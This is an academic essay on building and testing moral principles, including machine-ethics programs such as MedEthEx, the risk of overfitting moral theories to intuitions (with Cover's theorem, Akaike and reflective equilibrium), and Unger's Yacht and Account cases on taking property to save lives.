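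The proof assumes that the two possibilities for the other grant balance exactly. If they don't, the answers carry some information about equality, but the program can misread it. Someone who thinks Ann should get slightly more than half of all grants might favour her in every comparison, and the program would then give her every grant.

This problem affects any norm about how benefits or burdens are shared across cases. MedEthEx used three principles from a standard list of four in medical ethics, leaving out justice, which Anderson and colleagues hoped to add later. If justice concerns how treatment is shared among patients, they couldn't expect to learn its weight from verdicts about one patient at a time. They would have to ask about whole policies, such as one grant each or two for Ann. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to state their priorities first and then using those priorities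 to interpret their choices.

Forcing a choice can also hide how divided someone is. Flanigan and Si quote an interview participant who had to choose between a kidney patient who had a dependent and would live 10 more years and one who had no dependents and would live 20. "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision," the participant said. A program that records only the choice can't distinguish it from one made easily.

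They simulated the effects with 40 sets of true weights on five features. When the simulated people were torn or indifferent, they flipped a coin, went by the most heavily weighted feature that clearly favoured one option, or chose the candidate most like themselves. The last habit did the most damage. The learned rule lost 2.6% of the value at stake on average, but 39% in the worst case. Letting people report that they were undecided made the estimated weights much more accurate. In one setting, after 100 questions, the weights were off by a total of 0.014, compared with 0.16 when people always had to choose. Real people would probably show a smaller improvement, because the program was given the general form of the process that made the simulated people undecided.

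### Does the method assume the exceptions it finds?

The Andersons say that Ross's theory has an advantage in allowing for "needed exceptions". Lucas and Comstock (2015), in *Do machines have prima facie duties?*, reply that this begs the question. They discuss EthEl, a robot the Andersons designed to decide when to remind an elderly patient to take her medicine and when to report a refusal. EthEl uses the same principle as MedEthEx. Its exceptions to respect for autonomy reflect the experts' verdicts, so finding them in the learned principle can't show that they are justified. Lucas and Comstock hold that whether we are right to make these exceptions is a question for moral theory, and that we shouldn't treat the answer as data.

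The project's history supports them. Anderson and colleagues' first program, Jeremy, applied Bentham's utilitarianism by adding up pleasure and displeasure. The researchers then looked for another theory because utilitarianism can permit killing one person to save five, which they considered wrong. An intuition about exceptions had therefore shaped their choice of theory before any training began.

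Part of the reply to the critics, Lucas and Comstock, is that they also start from intuitions. They propose a program called HedonMed, which aims to produce enough happiness overall and respects autonomy only as far as this serves people's welfare. The manuscript of *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* accepts that HedonMed would begin with expert intuitions, and asks where else anyone could begin. HedonMed could later override those intuitions. But Lucas and Comstock also recommend their theory because, they say, it gives the intuitively correct verdicts in well-established cases, so they rely on the same kind of evidence.

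A better reply is that the method assumes particular verdicts but not the general principle. None of MedEthEx's four training cases involved harm without a loss of benefit, yet the principle it learned implied an answer for such cases, one that ethicists could have rejected. The principle GenEth learned from four cases gave wrong answers on the next two, which could not have happened if the method only returned what the ethicists had put in. A program can therefore discover which simple rules fit a set of verdicts and what those rules imply for other cases, but it can't discover that the verdicts were justified, so the objection succeeds on that point.

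### Experts' answers and right answers

Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, raise a related worry about choosing scores to get the desired verdict. Suppose a company could please 10,000 people by giving false testimony that sends an innocent manager to prison. To forbid this, they argue, the Andersons' system would have to score violating her autonomy at −10,001. If only one person would benefit, −2 would be enough. It is hard to see why her autonomy should matter more when more people would profit from violating it.

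This is a fair objection to a model that adds up scores and adjusts them for each case. It is less damaging to MedEthEx, whose clauses don't add scores across duties. A clause like the first one would protect the manager however many people stood to gain. But it would do so only because someone had judged a case in favour of autonomy over the greatest benefit on the scale, and that judgement could be wrong.

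In their defence, which Hooker and Kim quote, the Andersons say that long and deep thought about ethics produces expertise. Hooker and Kim answer that professionals' intuitions are no more reliable than other people's, but they admit that the review they cite is about whether ethicists live up to their beliefs and doesn't test their intuitions directly. Their stronger point is that a machine can't always avoid deciding matters on which ethicists disagree, as the Andersons would want it to. If EthEl does nothing while experts argue about whether it should report a refusal, the effect is the same as deciding not to report it.

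Even complete agreement among the people judging the cases would not show that the learned principle was right. Anderson and colleagues note that respect for autonomy became a separate principle of medical ethics after a recent shift away from paternalism. If they had instead consulted paternalistic doctors who all thought that the worker should keep pressing the religious patient to take the antibiotic, the program would have learned a principle with less protection for autonomous refusals. That principle might have predicted those doctors' other verdicts just as accurately. The two principles would imply different verdicts about the religious patient, so at least one would be wrong, but testing each against the judgments of the people who had supplied its training verdicts would not reveal the error.

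## When does fitting weights after the fact stop explaining anything?

The principle learned from paternalistic doctors might at least have predicted those doctors' other verdicts. If a builder changes a model's settings after every failure, the model may match every case considered so far but be unable to do even that.

Suppose a model gives killing someone a weight of 50 and saving a life a weight of 10. Leona, the surgeon who could use a healthy patient's organs to save others, must then kill him if that would save six people, since 60 exceeds 50. Nearly everyone thinks she may not. To fit that judgment, the builder could, for example, make the norm against killing absolute, add an exception under which doctors may never kill their own patients, or raise the threshold so that a killing has to save at least 1,000 people.

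| Model | Leona kills her patient to save six | A passer-by kills a stranger to save six | Leona kills her patient to save 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | Required | Required | Required |
| Absolute norm against killing | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Exception for doctors and patients | Forbidden | Required | Forbidden |
| Threshold of 1,000 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Required |

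Each repair gives the right verdict in the first column and commits the builder to something in the other two, so a single repair has some content. The problem arises when she is willing to revise those new commitments too. If people object to the passer-by's killing, she can extend the exception to strangers. If they think 2,000 lives would justify killing the patient, she can replace the absolute norm with a threshold. If three repairs are available after each counterexample, then after four counterexamples she can choose among 3⁴ = 81 models, and she will naturally pick one that fits. Her willingness to repair the model is then enough to explain why it agrees with every known verdict, whether or not its settings are correct.

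### Powers on overfitting

A model *overfits* when its adjustable settings let it match the known cases so closely that it predicts new cases badly. Powers argues that moral philosophers constantly risk this and have no standard way to guard against it.

Her argument starts from what scientists achieve with models. Biologists may have no exceptionless laws about cell membranes, but they have a model that predicts which substances can enter a cell. The Standard Model of particle physics predicted the Higgs boson even though it leaves out gravity. Moral philosophers could similarly use models to learn when it is wrong to lie or break a promise without first finding exceptionless moral laws, though they could then also make the same mistakes as other model-builders.

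Powers's main example is Kant, whose principle that we must always treat humanity, in any person, as an end and never merely as a means makes no distinction between men and women. Yet Kant defended the husband's superiority to his wife. Powers doesn't claim to know how he reasoned, but she describes the result as a model with an extra setting. Under the principle alone, unequal marriages are wrong, but people around Kant found them unremarkable. Adding the superiority of husbands makes the model fit their view.

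She finds four faults in a model like this. The added setting is ad hoc, so the model deserves little credit for the match. A builder who is free to add such settings could match any verdicts. The revised model also makes false predictions elsewhere, for example that unequal incomes and inequality in public life are acceptable. And it can't help anyone discover that the verdict about marriage was a mistake, because it was adjusted to fit that verdict. A more rigid model would have conflicted with the verdict and given Kant a reason to question it.

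The example illustrates the last fault better than the third. Most of Kant's neighbours presumably approved of the other inequalities too, so the extra setting would have predicted their verdicts quite well. It fails only as a guide to what is actually permissible. A statistician would probably call this biased data, which can spoil even a simple model, and reserve "overfitting" for a model that fits chance patterns in its data.

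Powers's evidence about current practice comes mostly from the trolley problem. She quotes Gideon Rosen's description of the usual method, in which a philosopher proposes a principle to explain why pushing the man off the bridge is wrong, and if anyone finds a counterexample, "it's back to the drawing board". She found 25 cases, many with variations, listed under the trolley problem in the index of a 2022 book by Frances Kamm. She sees the same pattern in work on self-defence and moral responsibility. She doesn't identify any recent principle as overfitted. She accepts that philosophers might have made all the right choices, but thinks it would be optimistic to assume so.

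### Better fit, worse predictions

Powers draws on an idea from the philosophy of science that Forster and Sober developed in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories* (1994). Extra adjustable settings always let a model fit known data at least as well, but they can make its predictions worse, because data contain chance variation as well as patterns and a flexible model fits both.

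Suppose someone judges that the hiker may burn the contents of one, two, three, five or six cabins to survive, but says she may not burn the contents of four because he misread that question late in the evening. A model with one setting, the largest number of owners whose property she may burn, gets the answer about four wrong. Adding an exception for exactly four owners makes the model match all six answers. But when someone asks him the next morning about burning four owners' boats, only the simpler model predicts his answer correctly.

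Forster and Sober rely on a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates from known data how accurately a family of curves will predict new data. The usual method is to find the curve in the family that makes the data most probable, take the natural logarithm of that probability and subtract the number of adjustable settings. An extra setting therefore has to raise the logarithm by more than 1, which means making the data more than about 2.7 times as probable, before we should expect it to improve predictions. This preference for fewer settings rests on expected accuracy and doesn't assume that the world is simple.

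Using the figure of 2.7 for moral verdicts would be a mistake. Akaike's result assumes that the data scatter randomly around the truth, and nobody knows how one philosopher's errors about 20 hand-picked cases are distributed. The general warning still applies, because accidents do affect verdicts. Nelkin and colleagues, for instance, found that people's answers shifted with how concretely the researchers told the story.

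### How many verdict patterns can seven weights fit?

For a model that simply adds up weights, we can work out exactly how little a good fit may show by using a theorem that the engineer Thomas Cover published in 1965. Several people had proved versions of it before him.

Take cases with two options. For each norm, record how much better the first option does than the second. The model multiplies each of these differences by the norm's weight, adds the results and prefers the first option if the total is positive. With *N* cases there are 2^*N* possible patterns of verdicts. If the model has *k* weights, the number of patterns that some choice of weights can fit is

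2 × [C(*N* − 1, 0) + C(*N* − 1, 1) + … + C(*N* − 1, *k* − 1)],

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* things from *n*. The cases have to be in *general position*, which means that in any group of *k* or fewer cases, we can't get one case's differences by multiplying the others' by constants and adding them up. Saving two lives at the cost of two owners' property, for example, just doubles saving one life at the cost of one owner's.

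A model with two weights, *L* for a life and *P* for one owner's property, shows how this works. The hiker might destroy

- one owner's property to save one life, which she may do if *L* − *P* > 0
- two owners' property to save one life, which she may do if *L* − 2*P* > 0
- one owner's property to save two lives, which she may do if 2*L* − *P* > 0.

The formula gives 2 × (1 + 2) = 6 of the 8 possible patterns. No weights can fit the other two, which treat the first case differently from both of the others. If the second and third totals are both positive, their sum, 3*L* − 3*P*, is positive, so *L* − *P* must be positive too. The same argument works if both are negative.

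Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds one case at a time. If some weights fit the old verdicts and leave the new case exactly tied, a tiny adjustment can tip the new case either way, so one old pattern of verdicts becomes two. If no such weights exist, the old verdicts determine the new one, and the pattern does not split. Requiring a tie removes one degree of freedom, so the number of patterns that split is the number that *k* − 1 weights could fit. Adding this to the old total gives the new total, and repeating the step gives the formula.

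Ross's first list had seven duties, so a model that gave each a fixed weight would have seven weights. The table shows how many patterns of verdicts this model could fit. The last column uses a further result from *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964) to give the share of those patterns that would leave one more case open. A case is open when some weights that fit all the old verdicts favour one option and others favour its rival.

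| Cases | Possible patterns | Patterns seven weights can fit | Share | Next case still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 128 | 128 | 100% | 98% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 932 | 91% | 82% |
| 14 | 16,384 | 8,192 | 50% | 58% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 87,592 | 8.4% | 38% |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 1,243,232 | 0.12% | 24% |

If coin tosses decided ten verdicts, a model with seven weights could fit them 91% of the time, so fitting ten verdicts is hardly evidence that the model is right. With thirty verdicts, the chance falls to about one in 860. It is one half at 14 cases, and Cover accordingly puts the capacity of such a model at two cases per weight. The last column may be more worrying, because even after thirty cases, about a quarter of the patterns the weights can fit would leave the next verdict open. Cover observes that people expect a large number of training cases to settle a model's answer to the next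 one, and that this expectation is misleading for random verdicts.

The theorem allows negative weights, and these are often absurd. In the cabin example, one pattern permits the hiker to destroy one or two owners' property to save one life, but not to destroy one owner's property to save two lives. Only negative weights fit this pattern, and they would make saving lives count against an act. With positive weights, the model can fit four patterns instead of six. With seven weights, the size of the reduction depends on the cases. There are 128 ways to assign positive or negative signs to the weights, and on average each allows about 233 of the 1,024 patterns on ten cases.

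The odds of one in 860 for a fit to thirty verdicts assume that every pattern of verdicts is equally probable. *Curse of dimensionality*, a 37steps essay on pattern recognition, criticises Cover's approach for this assumption, which is never true in practice. Almost everyone forbids killing for a trivial benefit, for example, and any sensible weights give that verdict. A fit to thirty real verdicts is therefore less impressive than those odds suggest, and a fit to ten is unimpressive even if every pattern is equally probable.

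Extra parameters make the problem worse, and letting any two of ten norms affect each other raised the number of parameters from 10 to 55. If each of the 45 pairs adds its own term to the total, the model can fit every pattern of verdicts on 55 cases in general position, and half the patterns on 110. Few philosophers test a principle on that many cases.

### Recasting a theory as a ranking of outcomes

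A philosopher can also match a theory's verdicts without adjusting any weights. *Consequentialism* holds that the right act is the one with the best outcome, which seems to conflict with the norm against killing Leona's patient. To *consequentialize* that norm, we count the killing as part of the outcome and rank "Leona kills her patient" below "six people die". She then produces the best outcome by leaving him alone. If she could kill him to stop two other surgeons from killing their patients, the ranking must also depend on who is acting to preserve the norm, so that from her position one killing by her is worse than two by other people.

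This method works for almost any theory. For someone who thinks property rights are absolute, we can rank a hiker freezing as better than a broken window, and for someone who doesn't believe in property we can reverse the ranking. Given ten cases with two possible verdicts each, the method can produce all 1,024 patterns of verdicts. Robert Nozick considered a similar manoeuvre in 1974 and dismissed it as "gimmicky".

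*The Big Picture in Normative Ethics* examines what this charge could mean by comparing consequentializing with a recipe from the philosophy of science. André Kukla's recipe turns any scientific theory into a rival on which the theory is true while somebody is observing and different laws apply when nobody is. No observation could distinguish the two, but no scientist would take the rival seriously. Consequentializing is less bizarre. Amartya Sen and John Broome had already used the ideas of goodness and consequence in similar ways, and many consequentializers think the resulting theories are at least as attractive as the traditional ones.

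Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin complained more specifically that recipes like Kukla's produce theories that are superfluous and parasitic. A consequentialized theory is superfluous because it gives no new verdicts. But it does explain the old ones differently, since it implies that Leona must not kill her patient because of how the outcomes rank. The charge that it is parasitic is more serious. Paul Hurley objects that the ranking can be "an explanatory fifth wheel", because the philosopher got it by copying verdicts that another theory had already explained.

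The chapter's answer is that someone has to copy a rival theory's verdicts only if she aims to match that theory. She might have reached the same ranking without it. Douglas Portmore proposes doing this by revising our judgements about which acts are right and our judgements about which outcomes rank higher in light of each other until they agree.

That answer shows that a ranking could explain the verdicts, but not that a given ranking does. If Leona's only reason for ranking a killing by her as worse than six deaths is that she may not kill, then the ranking can't explain why she may not. It would need independent support, and we can check its other implications. Suppose she wakes from an accident with no memory of whether she killed her patient yesterday and saved the six, or left him alone and let them die. If the ranking reflects what matters from her position, she should apparently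 hope that the six are dead. Someone who finds that hard to accept has an intuition against the ranking, and nobody chose the ranking with that intuition in mind.

The recipe predicts nothing because it can accommodate anything, but each theory it produces is as definite about which acts are right as the theory it copies. The chapter similarly concludes that the objections to these recipes are overstated, though it says more examples that don't depend on a recipe would be welcome. Its model for such examples is Derek Parfit's argument that the best versions of three rival moral traditions agree about which acts are wrong. That argument depends on the details of those three versions, so nobody could apply it to an arbitrary theory.

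### When is a revision sound?

Shafer-Landau said that every moral theorist revises principles in light of cases, so if every revision after a counterexample were suspect, all moral theories would be suspect. Powers also accepts that a good model should fit existing data and that nobody should build one without looking at any data.

Philosophers of science call this *accommodation*, meaning the use of known evidence to construct a theory, and contrast it with prediction. Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is defective only when the methods used fail to guard against overfitting. A modeler does nothing wrong by accommodating her data if she adds a parameter only when it improves the fit enough to justify the added complexity. A successful prediction is still useful to people who can't watch her work, because it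 is some evidence that she was careful.

On a view that *State of the field* describes as now common, a theory predicts an already known fact if the scientists didn't use that fact to construct the theory. This matters in ethics, where most of the good cases are decades old. If someone works out a property norm from cases about boats, without having Feinberg's cabin case in mind, the norm can still predict his verdict about the cabin.

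Accommodation even has one advantage over prediction. Dellsén (2021), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that data are less likely to be fabricated or manipulated when scientists design a hypothesis to fit them, since the scientists had no prediction to protect when they collected the data. Moral philosophers rarely fabricate intuitions, but someone who derives a verdict from her own theory and then asks whether it seems right may find that it does because she wants it to. Verdicts reached before the theory existed don't have this problem.

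A revision can be sound because it predicts verdicts that the builder didn't use, which gives us some reason to trust its further predictions. It can also be sound because there is a reason for it that doesn't depend on the verdicts, and then it may also explain them. A threshold of 1,000 lives predicts many verdicts, and might get most of them right, without explaining why 1,000 is enough and 999 isn't.

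The exception for doctors and patients could have an independent reason. People who feared that a surgeon might kill them for their organs would stay away from hospitals, and some would die as a result. If this is why Leona may not kill her patient, the exception should also cover nurses and ambulance crews, who need people's trust too, but not a passer-by on a bridge. It should also be weaker where nobody could find out. Many people will reject that last implication, which counts against the reason. But even a bad reason is better than an exception with no reason, because a reason has implications we can test.

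### Powers's remedies

Scientists guard against overfitting by holding back some of their data and testing the finished model on it. Powers doubts that this would work in ethics, because it isn't clear how we should choose which verdicts to hold back, or whether we have enough good ones to spare any. Scientists also prefer the simpler of two equally good models. Powers would use simplicity only to break ties, since a more complex moral model may explain more or cover more cases, and we don't know how to weigh that against its complexity. Finally, scientists are suspicious of a model whose results differ from those of most others. But moral models give the same verdicts on easy cases and different ones on harming one person to save many, and no one should settle that question by counting models.

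She also considers restricting which verdicts we use. If we could fit models only to correct verdicts, the problem would disappear, but this amounts to telling philosophers to make better moral judgments. Ignoring intuitions altogether would leave most philosophers with nothing to check their models against.

Powers proposes giving priority to cases that a simple rule can generate and that all call for the same kind of evaluation. She illustrates this with Edmund Gettier's counterexamples to the theory that knowledge is justified true belief, in which somebody has good reasons for a belief that turns out true only by luck. After she explains these to students, they can nearly always invent their own within five minutes, so the cases seem to share some clear structure. "You can harm one person to save many" is a similar rule. It generates both the side-track and footbridge versions of the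 trolley problem, so a model of such choices should account for both.

Powers is less sure about Kamm's *Tractor Case*. A tractor is also heading for the five people, and if you turn the trolley away from them, it will hit one person whose body will stop the tractor. In a second version, the trolley still hits the person but stops the tractor by pressing a switch, so hitting the person doesn't help save anyone from it. Powers suspects that generating these cases would take an extra clause about tractors. If a model of harming one to save many gives a strange verdict about them, we might conclude that we shouldn't have applied it to them, and keep the model unchanged. A moral law would still have to give the right verdict about them, because a law has no exceptions.

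This advice would stop some bad repairs, but both tractor cases arguably do fit her rule, since in each you harm one person to save five. She also admits that she has no test for when a rule is too complex. A builder could therefore dismiss an awkward case as badly formed after seeing the verdict, which would be a fourth way to rescue a model. The restriction helps only if the builder adopts it before knowing which cases will cause trouble.

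The other weakness is that odd cases are sometimes the most informative. Kamm's two tractor cases differ in whether the person's body stops the tractor but hold much else constant, so they are a good test of whether using someone's body matters. Ordinary cases rarely separate considerations so cleanly. Powers concedes that some strange cases may be very important for reasons unrelated to overfitting, but strange cases can also separate rival models, which is one of the best defences against overfitting. It seems better to use odd cases to choose between existing models than to add a new setting for each case.

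Her doubts about holding cases back also seem too strong. Her students show that new cases are easy to produce, and people who haven't heard of the model can judge them. Even two untested cases revealed a lot about GenEth's driving principle. The judges may share the builder's mistakes, as with the paternalistic doctors, but the test would still measure how well the model predicts their judgments.

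### Checking a revision of the property norm

The builder should fix the model's settings, and the rule for which cases to include, before seeing the test verdicts. She should test the model on cases she didn't use to build it, and count every adjustment she tried, including the ones she abandoned.

Suppose a model gives saving a life a weight of 100 and property a weight of 1 for every $1,000 it would cost to replace. It allows the hiker to burn $5,000 worth of furniture, since 5 is less than 100. The model's builder then considers Thomson's case of the last photograph of your dead mother. Replacing the paper costs about a dollar, so the model allows rescuers to burn the photograph to save a child, but the builder agrees with Thomson that they may not.

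One repair adds an exception for photographs of dead parents. Another, closer to Thomson's suggestion, replaces an item's price with how much its owner values it. Owners score their possessions from 0 to 10 before hearing about any emergency, and the property norm's weight is the score multiplied by a setting *c*. The photograph scores 10, so protecting it requires 10*c* > 100. The furniture scores 2, so allowing the hiker to burn it requires 2*c* < 100. Any *c* between 10 and 50 fits both verdicts, and the builder writes down 20 before going further.

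She then asks other people for three new cases in which someone could destroy property to save a life, and for their verdict on each. The cases involve a fully insured $200,000 yacht that its owner never uses (score 1), a $10 wooden box that the owner's dead son carved (score 9), and $50 worth of ordinary logs belonging to a miser who can't bear to part with anything (score 10). The verdicts in the last column are invented, but they seem likely from people who agree with Thomson about the photograph.

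| May someone destroy it to save a life? | Price only | Price, with an exception for photographs | Owner's attachment, *c* = 20 | The judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The yacht | No (200) | No (200) | Yes (20) | Yes |
| The box | Yes (0.01) | Yes (0.01) | No (180) | No |
| The miser's logs | Yes (0.05) | Yes (0.05) | No (200) | Yes |

The exception for photographs fixes the one verdict that prompted it but makes no difference to any of the new cases, as we should expect of an ad hoc repair. The attachment norm has the same number of numerical settings as the original, and it gets two of the three verdicts right where the original gets one. There is also a reason for it that doesn't depend on the photograph case. A right protects its holder's interests, so it should be stronger when more of what the holder cares about is at stake.

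Two out of three is weak evidence, though, and it would be weaker still if the builder had first tried weights based on a thing's age and on whether it was irreplaceable. A model that answered at random would get all three verdicts right one time in eight. If she had tried three such models and reported only the best, the chance of a perfect score would rise to 1 − (7/8)³, or about 33%, so judging the reported score requires counting the abandoned attempts.

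The builder can't fix the wrong answer about the miser's logs by adjusting the norm's weight. The logs have the same score as the photograph, so no value of *c* can both protect the photograph and let the hiker burn the logs. She might restrict the norm to reasonable attachments, since a son's grief for his mother seems to deserve more respect than a miser's attachment to his firewood. But she would need to say which attachments are reasonable without asking whether the hiker may burn the thing, or her norm would be circular in the way Thomson complained of. She would also need new cases to test the restricted norm on, because she has already used the yacht, the box and the logs.

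## When the model and an intuition disagree, which should change?

The attachment norm protected the miser's logs, but the judges would let the hiker burn them. The builder blamed her norm for the disagreement, though she could have blamed the judges, who may dislike misers. A fairer person might respect the miser's attachment to his firewood as much as a father's attachment to the box his dead son carved.

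The usual way to decide is reflective equilibrium, a method John Rawls named. Someone begins with the judgements she is most confident of, some about cases and some about general principles, and looks for conflicts among them. When she finds one, she gives up whichever side she has less reason to believe, then checks whether the change creates new conflicts. She may revise any judgement, including those she began with. She reaches equilibrium when her principles and her judgements about cases support each other, though a new case can always upset it.

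The method depends on telling which judgements deserve more confidence. In *Moral Intuition*, McMahan imagines someone who suspects that her beliefs about abortion come from a religious education she now rejects. She can start instead from related beliefs that she trusts more.

Dropping a principle at the first counterexample is a bad policy when verdicts can be wrong. Suppose someone judges 20 cases and has an independent 95% chance of being right about each. The chance that she gets at least one wrong is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, so even a correct principle would probably conflict with at least one of her verdicts. Williamson (2023) calls this weakness "error-fragility" in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*.

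### A yacht and a bank account

Unger (1996), in *Living High and Letting Die*, describes two ways of taking a billionaire's property to save lives. In the *Yacht*, you work on his waterfront estate and see a woman in danger of drowning, with a hurricane due within the hour. You can save her only by taking his motor yacht without permission. The trip will do a few million dollars in damage, including over a million that insurance won't cover and you can't repay. You take the yacht and save her.

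In the *Account*, you are an accountant at a firm that handles a billionaire's money. You secretly move a million dollars from his account to UNICEF through many small anonymous donations. He will never notice, and 10,000 fewer children will die in the next few months.

Unger reports, without giving figures, that most people think taking the yacht was good and moving the money was wrong. Let *L* be the weight of a life, *Y* the weight against damaging the yacht and *A* the weight against taking the million. The verdicts require *L* > *Y* and *A* > 10,000*L*, so *A* must be more than 10,000 times *Y*. Yet the billionaire loses at least as much money in the Yacht case, and he notices the loss.

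A builder can fit both verdicts by adding a setting that discounts distant lives. If *A* is no greater than *Y*, a distant child has to count for less than a ten-thousandth as much as the woman in the water. A rescuer with one helicopter would then have to save one nearby swimmer and let 9,000 children abroad die for lack of a vaccine, which hardly anyone would accept.

The builder could instead give extra weight to fraud and breach of professional trust, which occur only in the Account. Unger tests this with two more cases. In one, a billionaire relies on your honesty, and you forge his signature to take his yacht and rescue a drowning woman. Most people still approve. In the other, you are a student delivering sandwiches to the accountants' office, and you move the million and announce what you have done. Most people still disapprove. So neither fraud nor professional trust seems to explain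 the difference.

### Explaining an intuition away

Unger thinks we should keep the verdict on the Yacht and reject the one on the Account, which he blames on a habit he calls *futility thinking*. If all we knew was that some people were in great need, we would see a strong reason to help them. But we also know that most of the world's neediest people will suffer whatever we do. We think of them mainly as members of a hopelessly large group, so saving some of them seems to make almost no difference, and we wrongly conclude that there is no strong reason to act. The drowning woman's need is so conspicuous that we don't think about her in this way.

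He is surely right that the reasoning is bad. The deaths you can't prevent don't make it less important to prevent the ones you can. It is harder to establish whether this reasoning causes the verdict on the Account. The table lists some of the variants he uses, with the verdicts he attributes to most people.

| Case | What you take | Whom you save | Verdict | Emergency? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | A yacht | A woman in the waves | Good | Yes |
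| Large Deposit | Over a million dollars, paid as a deposit on a rented yacht | A woman in the waves | Good | Yes |
| Key Call | An antique key that leads to one of ten airport bombs | Several unknown travellers | Good | Yes |
| Account | A million dollars | 10,000 distant children | Wrong | No |
| Yacht Ferry | A yacht, to carry supplies | Several hundred people in a distant poor country | Wrong | No |
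| African Earthquake | A private jet, to carry medicine | Many people in a village where you once lived | Wrong | Yes |

The Large Deposit and the Yacht Ferry are a clever pair because they show that it doesn't matter much whether you take money or a boat. But the Key Call is awkward for Unger. Nobody is conspicuous, and many people will die at other airports anyway, yet most people approve. He explains this by adding a second factor, dramatic trouble, which also breaks the habit. An earthquake is dramatic too, but people disapprove of taking the jet. Unger says this is because you have heard on the radio about thousands of similar villages, so the needs of your own are no longer conspicuous.

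His explanation of our errors is itself a model that can be adjusted to fit our judgments. He can explain approval by citing whichever factor is present, and disapproval by citing whichever is absent. Because he claims only that these factors often free us from futility thinking, the earthquake case doesn't refute his account, but the account also predicts little about the next case.

In a review of *Living High and Letting Die*, Feldman (1998) finds a different problem in Unger's last chapter. Unger argues in earlier chapters that it is seriously wrong to throw away a letter from UNICEF when a $100 donation would save 30 children. In the last chapter, he says that "wrong" means roughly "not close enough to the standards in play in this conversation". He adds that by everyday standards it is correct to call throwing the letter away acceptable. Feldman points out that even a miser can agree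 that very demanding standards would require him to give.

If Unger's view of the word "wrong" also covers the Account, then people who condemn the accountant in ordinary conversation may be saying something true. There would then be no error to explain by futility thinking. Unger replies that we may do something immoral by sticking to lenient standards. But "immoral" should depend on the conversation as much as "wrong" does, as Feldman observes, so Unger's reply doesn't show that the demanding standards are better.

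### Kamm's reply, and an exception for emergencies

Frances Kamm, who devised the Tractor Case, replied to Unger that a factor can matter in one context and not in another, so distance may matter elsewhere even if it makes no difference between two particular cases. This is close to Kagan's objection to Rachels. Kamm also advises against dismissing a response to a case just because it conflicts with a simple principle. She would look for a more complicated principle that explains all the responses, then ask whether it expresses something that matters morally.

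Her first point weakens Unger's method of changing a feature or two at a time. He anticipates the point by listing 14 features of the Yacht case that might matter in combination. He says the African Earthquake case shares all but one of them, since you steal the jet but "just take" the yacht. But the list includes physical proximity, and by the time you take the jet you have flown back to a distant city, so the test is less complete than he suggests.

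A builder who follows Kamm's advice might add an emergency exception to the property norm. This fits five of the six verdicts in the table and misses only the African Earthquake. Since she would be choosing the exception after seeing the verdicts, it also needs a justification that doesn't depend on them.

One possible reason is that emergencies are much rarer than chronic need. In an exchange on Econlib, an economics website, Bryan Caplan defended stealing from Bill Gates to save your child's life. A critic replied that the same principle would cover 100 million of India's poorest people, each of whom could ward off starvation for a year or two with $1,000, and that the $100 billion total would wipe out Gates's fortune. Unger's principle covers only takings that fall far short of a truly serious loss, but a series of them can still ruin someone, as when 1,000 accountants each take a million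 dollars from the same billionaire. An emergency exception costs an owner very little by comparison, so he keeps most of what the right was meant to protect.

Suppose the estate overlooks a dangerous beach, where somebody needs rescuing every week at a cost of a million dollars each time. If the exception depends on emergencies being rare, it should be weaker here. Unger's explanation, by contrast, seems to imply that people would still approve of the rescues, because each swimmer is as conspicuous as the last. Asking people about this case would help us tell whether the exception is defensible or a bias. Until someone does, it seems reasonable to be confident in the verdict on the Yacht and tentative about the one on the Account. An owner has a real interest in keeping some control over his fortune, but it is hard to believe that this interest outweighs 10,000 lives when only one accountant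 is involved.

### Does expecting error favour simpler norms?

Hanson (2002), in *Why health is not special*, gives a more general reason to resist extra settings. He compares finding a moral principle to fitting a curve to data points. If large regions of the data are suspect, we should give those points less credence and draw a smoother curve. Similarly, the more error we expect in our intuitions, the more we should prefer simple principles that depend less on context. He says this "might, but need not" lead us to very simple principles such as utilitarianism.

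Zhao's *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?* uses probability to show how such reasoning could work. On a theory like Ross's, each kind of act, such as injuring people or breaking promises, has its own moral status, so ten kinds of act allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of right and wrong. A theory with a single basic principle allows far fewer. When both theories fit our judgements equally well, the single principle deserves more credit because it could more easily have failed to fit them.

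Suppose the single principle allows just one pattern and conflicts with two of our ten judgements. We start out equally confident in the two theories, and each judgement has an independent probability *q* of being correct. If the single principle is true, the probability of our making exactly these judgements is *q*⁸(1 − *q*)². If the pluralist theory is true and all its patterns are equally likely in advance, the probability is 1/1,024, whatever *q* is. The odds in favour of the single principle are the first probability divided by the second.

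| Chance that each judgement is correct | Which theory is more probable? |
|---|---|
| 99% | The pluralist theory, by about 11 to 1 |
| 95% | The single principle, by about 1.7 to 1 |
| 80% | The single principle, by about 6.9 to 1 |
| 60% | The single principle, by about 2.8 to 1 |
| 50% | Neither |

Hanson's argument holds for the first three rows. Two conflicts are strong evidence against the single principle if our judgements are almost always right, but they matter much less if one judgement in five is wrong. But as the error rate rises further, the simple theory's advantage shrinks. At a 50% error rate, our judgements are no better than coin tosses, so they give us no reason to change what we believed beforehand.

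People also start with different expectations about how simple moral explanations will be. Zhao observes that philosophers who think moral facts are part of the natural world tend to expect simple explanations, while those who think moral facts are separate from it have less reason to. Ross, whom Zhao quotes, wrote that "loyalty to the facts is worth more than a symmetrical architectonic". Zhao also argues that this justification for valuing simplicity presupposes that there are moral facts for a theory to get right. Someone who thinks moral claims only express attitudes would need another reason to value it.

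A preference for simplicity requires us to give up our intuition about either the Account or the Yacht, but it does not settle which one. "Never take another's property" and "take property whenever this saves a life and ruins nobody" are both simple norms. The first fits the usual verdict on the Account and conflicts with the one on the Yacht, and the second does the reverse.

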